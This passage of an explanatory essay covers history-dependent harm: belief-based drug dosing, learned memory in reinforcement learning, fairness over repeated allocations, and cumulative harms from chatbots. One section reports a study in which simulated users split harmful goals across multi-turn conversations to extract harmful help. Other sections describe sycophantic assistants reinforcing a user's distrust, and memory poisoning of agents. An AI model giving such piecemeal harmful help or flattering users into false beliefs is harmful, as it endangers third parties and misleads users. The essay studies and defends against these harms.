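The comparison used 1,000 virtual patients over six treatment cycles. When the dose depended only on the most probable version of each patient, grade 4 became more common with each cycle, even though the method used the patients' blood counts. When the dose depended on the whole collection of possible versions, both grades became considerably less common in later cycles. Combining the collection with reinforcement learning worked about as well.

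This is good evidence for keeping track of uncertainty instead of settling on a best guess. But the virtual patients came from a model of the drug much like the one behind the dosing methods, so the test shows little about what happens when the model is wrong. The method that minimised this risk also planned only one dose ahead to save computation. Like the agent that looks one test ahead, it would never choose a dose because the result might help in choosing later ones.

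### Summaries that an agent can learn

To update a belief, the agent needs a model of how the hidden condition changes and what it causes. Subramanian and colleagues describe a Bayesian approach that keeps a probability for each of several models, draws one at random at each step and acts as if it were true. This can be a good way to explore, but not with the two opioid patients, because at $b = 0.5$ the agent would act half the time as if the patient were certainly tolerant, and would average about −23.

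The simplest substitute for a belief is a window of recent observations and actions. An agent whose window holds only the latest test result cannot distinguish one clear result from two, so it gains nothing from the test doses. It would do better with a memory that counts clear results from zero to two, which is all the two-test plan needs.

Sometimes a designer can find a short summary that works without a model. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine that gradually wears out. At each step an operator can run it or pay to inspect it. Whatever the rate of wear, the machine's condition at the last inspection and the time since then are enough to choose the best action, so an agent can learn what to do without being told the rate. For a patient, the equivalent might be the last reliable assessment of tolerance and every dose since. The comparison is inexact because an inspection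 reveals the machine's true condition, whereas a test dose only shifts the probabilities.

When nobody knows the right summary, an algorithm can learn one. Subramanian and colleagues call a summary $Z_t$ an approximate information state if it nearly meets the two conditions for an agent state:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid H_t, A_t] - \hat r(Z_t,A_t)\,\big| \le \varepsilon, \qquad d\big(\mathbb{P}(Z_{t+1} \mid H_t,A_t),\ \hat P(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t,A_t)\big) \le \delta.$$

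Here $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the agent's predictions of the reward and the next summary, and $d$ measures the distance between two probability distributions. The errors ε and δ limit how far the agent's estimate of its future return can be from the true optimum. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) gives the limit for discounted rewards as

$$\big|V(H_t) - \hat V(Z_t)\big| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma\,\delta\,\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

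where $V$ is the best return possible with the full history, $\hat V$ is the estimate based on the summary, and $\bar r$ is the size of the largest reward. For tasks of a fixed length, Subramanian and colleagues prove that a policy based on the summary loses at most twice the corresponding error.

ε is divided by $1-\gamma$ because an error in predicting the reward can recur at every step. δ is divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$ because an error in predicting the next summary also makes later predictions less accurate. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and the largest reward is 10. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 19 points, and no policy could earn more than 100. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 1,990 points, which exceeds the 1,000 that any policy could earn, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The theory is therefore least useful for harms that take a long time to appear. The 2025 paper also derives a tighter limit.

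The two conditions must hold for every history, including rare ones, as a safety guarantee should require. But training only reduces the average error on the available data. A rare harmful history barely affects that average, so the true ε could be large even when the training error is small.

### What recurrent networks remember

A recurrent network updates its memory from the previous memory, the last action and the new observation, in the same way that a belief is updated. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) asked whether the memory also holds similar information to the belief. They trained five types of network with a version of Q-learning on tasks whose correct beliefs they could calculate or approximate, and measured how many bits of information each network's memory held about the belief.

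One task was a T-maze like the one Allen and colleagues used, with a 50-step corridor between the clue and the turn. During training, the network's information about the belief rose along with the agent's return. No network with less than 5 bits of this information earned the maximum return, and a complete record of the belief would take about 6.7 bits. LSTMs, a widely used type of network, had difficulty learning the task. This correlation cannot show that a network uses the information it holds, but it suggests that training on reward alone can lead a network to store something close to a belief.

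The networks learned this without a model of the environment, but their training still depended on the histories they encountered. When the researchers made the agents act more randomly, the agents' memory held less information about the belief. In a hospital, a patient with an unusual treatment history could also cause an agent's memory to hold less information about the belief.

### Hidden toxicity and resistance

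Kar and colleagues tested a learned memory on a simulated patient with two hidden variables, toxicity and resistance. The agent sees only the patient's current health and chooses no treatment, mild treatment or aggressive treatment. Treatment adds to toxicity, which lowers later health. Aggressive treatment also builds resistance, which makes later treatments less effective. Both variables fade slowly. The reward at each step is the patient's health minus a penalty for treatment, with 50 points added for recovery or subtracted for failure.

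Their method trains two networks together. One chooses the next memory state, and the other chooses the treatment. If $\pi$ is the combined probability of both choices, the algorithm adjusts the networks in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{t:H}\,\nabla \log \pi(Z_t, A_t \mid Z_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t)\Big],$$

where $R_{t:H}$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the run. In effect, the algorithm treats remembering as another kind of action, and makes a choice of memory state more likely when high rewards tend to follow it.

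For the treatment task, the memory had only three states. Kar and colleagues compared it with two versions of Subramanian and colleagues' method, which train a summary to predict rewards and observations. They trained each method for a million steps with each of ten random seeds. The reward-trained memory had better average results than both predictive methods on the treatment task and four others. It also had the highest median when they compared the best policy from each seed.

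The paper shows the treatment results only as graphs, without a numerical margin, and doesn't list the task among those where the method's best policies stood out. Every simulated patient also starts with the same health and no toxicity or resistance, so the agent begins with a known history, and everything that builds up afterwards comes from its own treatments. The experiment shows that a very small memory can help an agent manage accumulating harm, but it doesn't show that the agent could handle a patient who arrives with an unknown amount of toxicity.

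### How a memory can lose a harm that the reward omits

Toxicity affects the reward in that simulation because it lowers the patient's health. If it instead damaged the heart without changing the health score, the network's choice of memory state to record the damage would not affect later rewards. The update for that choice would average zero, so training would not teach the network to keep the information. With only three memory states, the network would probably use all of them for things that do affect the reward.

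The theory of information states allows the same omission. Subramanian and colleagues describe a problem whose state has two parts, where the reward depends only on the first part and the second never influences the first. An agent can ignore the second part without losing any reward. This result still holds if the first part is pain and the second is heart damage, so an agent that forgets every earlier dose of a heart-damaging drug may count as optimal.

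Lambrechts and colleagues observed something similar in practice when they gave a network noisy measurements of randomly drifting variables that had nothing to do with the task. During training, the network's memory held less and less information about these variables and more about the useful ones, and both trends continued long after the policy was as good as it could be. But with four added variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the useful ones, because the added variables varied so much. A designer therefore cannot count on a network either to keep information the task doesn't need or to erase it.

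The chemotherapy agents that Kiram and colleagues trained had a strong incentive to use memory. Their reward at each step was the fraction of normal cells remaining, minus the fraction of tumour cells remaining, minus the dose. The normal cells were hidden, but the best recurrent agent's history included its past rewards. It also had the dose and a noisy measurement of the tumour, so it could have estimated the fraction of normal cells by adding the dose and the tumour fraction to the reward. A hospital could not supply this reward during treatment without measuring the normal cells.

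Training a memory to predict future measurements can lead it to keep more information than the reward requires. If doctors measure liver enzymes and earlier doses help predict them, a predictive memory should retain something about those doses even if the reward covers only pain. This training may reduce the reward the agent earns when memory is small, as Kar and colleagues' results suggest, because the network also has to predict things that don't matter. It would not help with heart failure that appears years after the last measurement.

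Lambrechts and colleagues suggest training a network explicitly to retain information about the belief, in addition to maximizing reward. This requires the correct beliefs during training. A simulator could provide them, but only if it includes the harmful variable. When a designer already knows about the harm, such as heart damage from doxorubicin, it is simpler to track the total dose outside the learned memory and give it to the agent at every step. If earlier treatment is unrecorded, the agent needs a probability distribution over that total.

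## Where else does harm depend on history that an AI system does not keep?

Whether another dose is safe can depend on how much a patient has already received. Similarly, who should get the next vaccine, loan or hospital appointment can depend on who got the earlier ones. An agent with no record of its past decisions can repeatedly favour the same people while each decision looks reasonable. In conversations with AI, a series of acceptable replies can also add up to something harmful.

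### Whose turn is it?

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months. The first plan sends 20,000 doses a month to A for two months, then the same to B. The second sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first plan A is 20,000 doses ahead after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three.

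The verdict therefore depends on when someone checks, and Alamdari and colleagues define four options:

- Long-term fairness considers only the end result, so it rates the two plans equally.
- Periodic fairness checks at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness checks after every step.
- Bounded fairness checks whenever some condition is met, such as after each million doses.

If each month's score is the negative of the gap between the countries, the plan that serves A first totals −80,000 and the other plan totals 0. But the size of the gap doesn't show which country was behind, and a designer may want a year in which B waits to cancel out a year in which A waits. Alamdari and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the average from each country's total and adding up the results over time. In the plan that serves A first, B's score is −10,000 − 20,000 − 10,000 = −40,000.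 A second year with the order reversed would bring it back to zero.

All these scores depend on history, so the agent's state should include each person's total so far. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough only if a finite automaton could compute the totals. A finite memory therefore can't count without limit, and neither can a reward machine, but most real tasks end before this matters.

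Their learning algorithm, FairQCM, uses counterfactual experiences, an idea from reward machines. After each real decision, the agent also learns what the result would have been if people had received different amounts beforehand. In one test, a shop baked a doughnut at each of 100 steps and chose which of five customers to give it to. The customers came and went at random, and a doughnut given to an absent customer was wasted. The reward was the sum of log(doughnuts so far + 1) over the customers, which favours equal shares. Giving 20 doughnuts to each customer scores 15.2, while giving all 100 to one scores 4.6.

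FairQCM scored higher than both a recurrent network and an agent that stored the same totals without the extra updates. It also did best in a simulated bank that had to lend equally often to two groups while making a 10% profit. The paper reports both results as graphs, without numerical margins.

As with reward machines, the extra updates can mislead the agent if past decisions change how people behave. Past decisions do not change how customers behave in the simulated doughnut shop, but real customers who are often turned away may stop coming.

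### What is lost when old wrongs fade

A total that never decays keeps growing, which can make learning harder in long tasks. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting it fade:

$$Z_t = \gamma_p Z_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the benefit a person receives at step $t$, and $\gamma_p$ is the fraction of the old total that survives each step. The formula has the same form as the decaying dose total Basu and colleagues used for insulin, so the total stays bounded however long the task lasts. A past benefit loses half its weight in 6.6 steps when $\gamma_p$ is 0.9 and in 69 steps when $\gamma_p$ is 0.99.

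This example adds numbers to one of theirs. Alice is a shop's only customer for ten days and gets a doughnut each day. Bob arrives on day 11, and from then on the daily doughnut goes to whoever has the lower remembered total of doughnuts.

| Fraction kept each day, $\gamma_p$ | Alice's remembered total after day 10 | Doughnuts Bob gets before Alice's next one | Alice's actual lead at that point |
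|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 3 | 7 |

After Bob's run of doughnuts, the two take turns, so Alice keeps the rest of her lead permanently. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that making up the whole difference could be unfair to Alice, since Bob was not there for the first ten days. But suppose that Bob was at the counter every day and the shop refused to serve him. The totals are still 10 and 0, so the method leaves just as much of the gap in place. Whatever the value of $\gamma_p$, the agent cannot distinguish the two cases without also knowing how many days each person had waited.

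With fading, an institution could also reduce what it owes people by making them wait. If the shop closes for 30 days after Alice's run and $\gamma_p$ is 0.9, her remembered total falls to about 0.3, and Bob gets only one doughnut before Alice gets her next.

Kumar and Yeoh point to research showing that people give less weight to older events when they judge fairness. This does not show that the person who lost out has recovered. A decaying total suits benefits that wear off better than it suits a missed vaccine or a refused mortgage, whose effects can last for years, as heart damage from doxorubicin does.

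Their practical argument is stronger. They trained agents to share two resources per step among ten people, two of whom always had high needs, so serving them produced more benefit. Agents with undiscounted totals did well in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps they were no fairer than agents with no memory. Agents with fading totals still learned fair policies.

An alternative to forgetting may be to store only the differences between people. If the aim is to help the worst-off person, the agent needs to know only how far ahead each of the others is. Under a fair policy, those leads stay small however long the task lasts. Alamdari and colleagues' lending agent stored this kind of difference, but Kumar and Yeoh did not test this approach.

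### When every reply looks acceptable

A safety check that reads one chatbot reply at a time has the same weakness as an allocator that ignores past allocations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, so a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to object. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same story until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

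Users can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that someone can divide a harmful goal among several harmless-looking requests. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) measured the effect of this in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*. They built 878 scenarios (432 malicious and 446 benign), each with a plan of about four steps. For 132 of the malicious ones, they compared stating the whole goal in one message with having a simulated user pursue it over a conversation, and used an automated classifier to judge whether the assistant gave harmful help.

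| Assistant | Harmful help, single message | Harmful help, full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% |

A longer conversation gives the assistant more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the rise. If the assistant had four independent chances to fail, each with a probability of 9.85%, it would give harmful help in about 34% of conversations, not 86%.

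The assistants and the existing safety filters that Guo and colleagues tested could all read the whole conversation, so the problem was not simply missing history. With Llama, the most effective filter cut harmful help to 30%, but the assistant then refused harmless requests in 55% of benign conversations, up from 9% with no filter. Guo and colleagues then trained a monitor to read the conversation before each reply and, when needed, tell the assistant to ask about the user's intent, change direction or refuse. The monitor had the same history as the filters but used it better, cutting harmful help to 9.85%, with needless refusals in 12% of benign conversations.

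These figures come from simulated users, single sessions and models smaller than today's best, so they do not show how often real users succeed. They also concern people who set out to do harm, whereas the user in Li, Jiang and Liu's example wants only reassurance.

Li and colleagues argue that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of AI use because it concentrates on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this "trajectory neglect". Gradual harm leaves no single reply to investigate, and other events in a person's life may explain it. They also caution that repeated use is not itself harm, since someone who talks to an assistant every day may be learning a language or feeling less lonely. Researchers therefore have to name a bad outcome in advance and test whether the AI caused it.

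Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a trial of this kind with 1,364 US adults. Some participants had no assigned AI. The rest discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions afterwards than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble. The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory.

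The AI in this trial kept no memory between sessions, yet participants felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, so the effect must have built up in the participants. Deleting an AI's memory therefore doesn't stop its effects from accumulating, but it removes one way of noticing them.

### A month with a friendly AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on dependence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether the conversations were about personal or political topics, and whether the AI remembered earlier chats.

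The study was designed to separate liking from wanting, the terms addiction researchers use for the pleasure an experience gives and the drive to repeat it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first three outcomes use 100-point scales, and the last two use standard deviations (SD).

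| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 points | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 points | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, a month later. The gap narrowed about equally because participants tired of the friendly versions and because they warmed to the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from single interactions, where a relationship-seeking AI has its greatest advantage. A reward based on first-session ratings would reflect an advantage nearly three times as large as the one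 in the twentieth session.

The researchers measured wanting by asking participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The rise was slightly steeper with friendlier versions, but this result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

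Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, and found this pattern in 23% of participants. That percentage means little alone, because about a quarter of people would show the pattern if both trends were random noise. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. For relationship-seeking AI combined with personal topics, the figure was one in 11. Part of this difference follows directly from the fact that liking fell in one group and rose in the other, and the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis of dependence.

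Two other trials found less. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall effect on social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the companion. This is a reason not to treat continued use as a sign of addiction.

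In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation, and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonelier people chose to use it more. The trial had no group without AI, so it could not show whether using a chatbot at all made a difference.

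The doses in these trials were small. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the AI for less than three and a half hours over the month, and the required minimums in the other two trials were similar, so the null results are weak evidence about someone who chats for hours every day. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covered a longer period. It followed users of the chatbot service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with people. But it was not a randomised trial, so people whose friendships were already failing may have turned to the AI more, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the follow-up.

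### How far the comparison with drugs goes

The adaptation model used earlier for tolerance and withdrawal makes four predictions that researchers could test with AI companions.

| Prediction for a drug | Evidence for relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| The effect fades at a steady dose | Engagement fell by 0.17 points per session on a 100-point scale |
| A larger dose restores the effect | Nobody in the trial had their dose raised, and the friendliest version appealed less than a moderately friendly one |
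| Stopping leaves the person worse off than before they started | Participants felt sadder as the end approached, but the trial did not track them after they lost access |
| The old dose has its full effect again after a break | The trial did not test this |

Only the first prediction has direct support, and boredom would also explain it. People tire of songs and games without becoming dependent on them. The sadness is closer to withdrawal, but people also feel sad when a holiday ends. Kirk and colleagues note that larger doses usually deepen drug dependence, whereas their most intense version put people off. They suggest the more likely harm in the general population is lost time, with AI use displacing sleep, exercise or friends.

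For now, withdrawal from an AI companion is only an analogy, so basing a taper for chatbot users on opioid data would be a mistake. But the trials support tracking how long someone has used a companion, because the same friendly reply had different effects in the first week and the fourth.

### The cost of remembering

An AI system that tracks a person's use over months has to keep information that could harm that person. A record of who received which loans is sensitive, and Alamdari and colleagues' lending agent also needs data on which protected group each applicant belongs to. Conversations reveal much more. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average. Those assigned to personal topics were 4 points more comfortable than the others after one week and 9 points more comfortable after four weeks.

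Kasneci and Kasneci cite studies in which attackers extracted private information from the memory of AI agents, and others in which they planted false memories that changed an agent's later behaviour. A mistaken memory can also do harm without an attacker. For example, if a system records a person's bad week as a lasting trait, it may treat them accordingly for months.

Memory could also help an AI manipulate someone. Li and colleagues describe how agreeable replies might encourage a user to return and disclose more, until the system can identify which fears to exploit. They present this as a mechanism to test, and direct evidence for it is limited. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered them, but memory made little difference to how much they liked it and none to their emotional or social health. The AI had no hidden goal, so the trial did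 not test manipulation.

Deleting old conversations reduces these risks but hides slow changes. A company that deletes everything after 30 days cannot tell whether someone's use has tripled in six months. Keeping a short summary, such as total minutes per week, would reveal the increase without recording anything the person wrote. Detecting an assistant that keeps confirming the same false belief would still require some record of what it told the user.

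Even a short summary can be misused. An estimate of how attached a user has become would help a safety monitor decide when to step in, but it would also help a company decide whom to pressure into renewing a subscription. Li and colleagues warn that concern about long-term harm must not justify unlimited surveillance, and they recommend consent, limited retention and narrowly defined uses. A company could apply this by giving the summary to a separate monitor but not to the model that writes the replies or to the marketing department. De Giacomo and colleagues' restraining bolt similarly reads the full record and passes on only what the agent needs. Users would still have to trust the company to maintain that separation.
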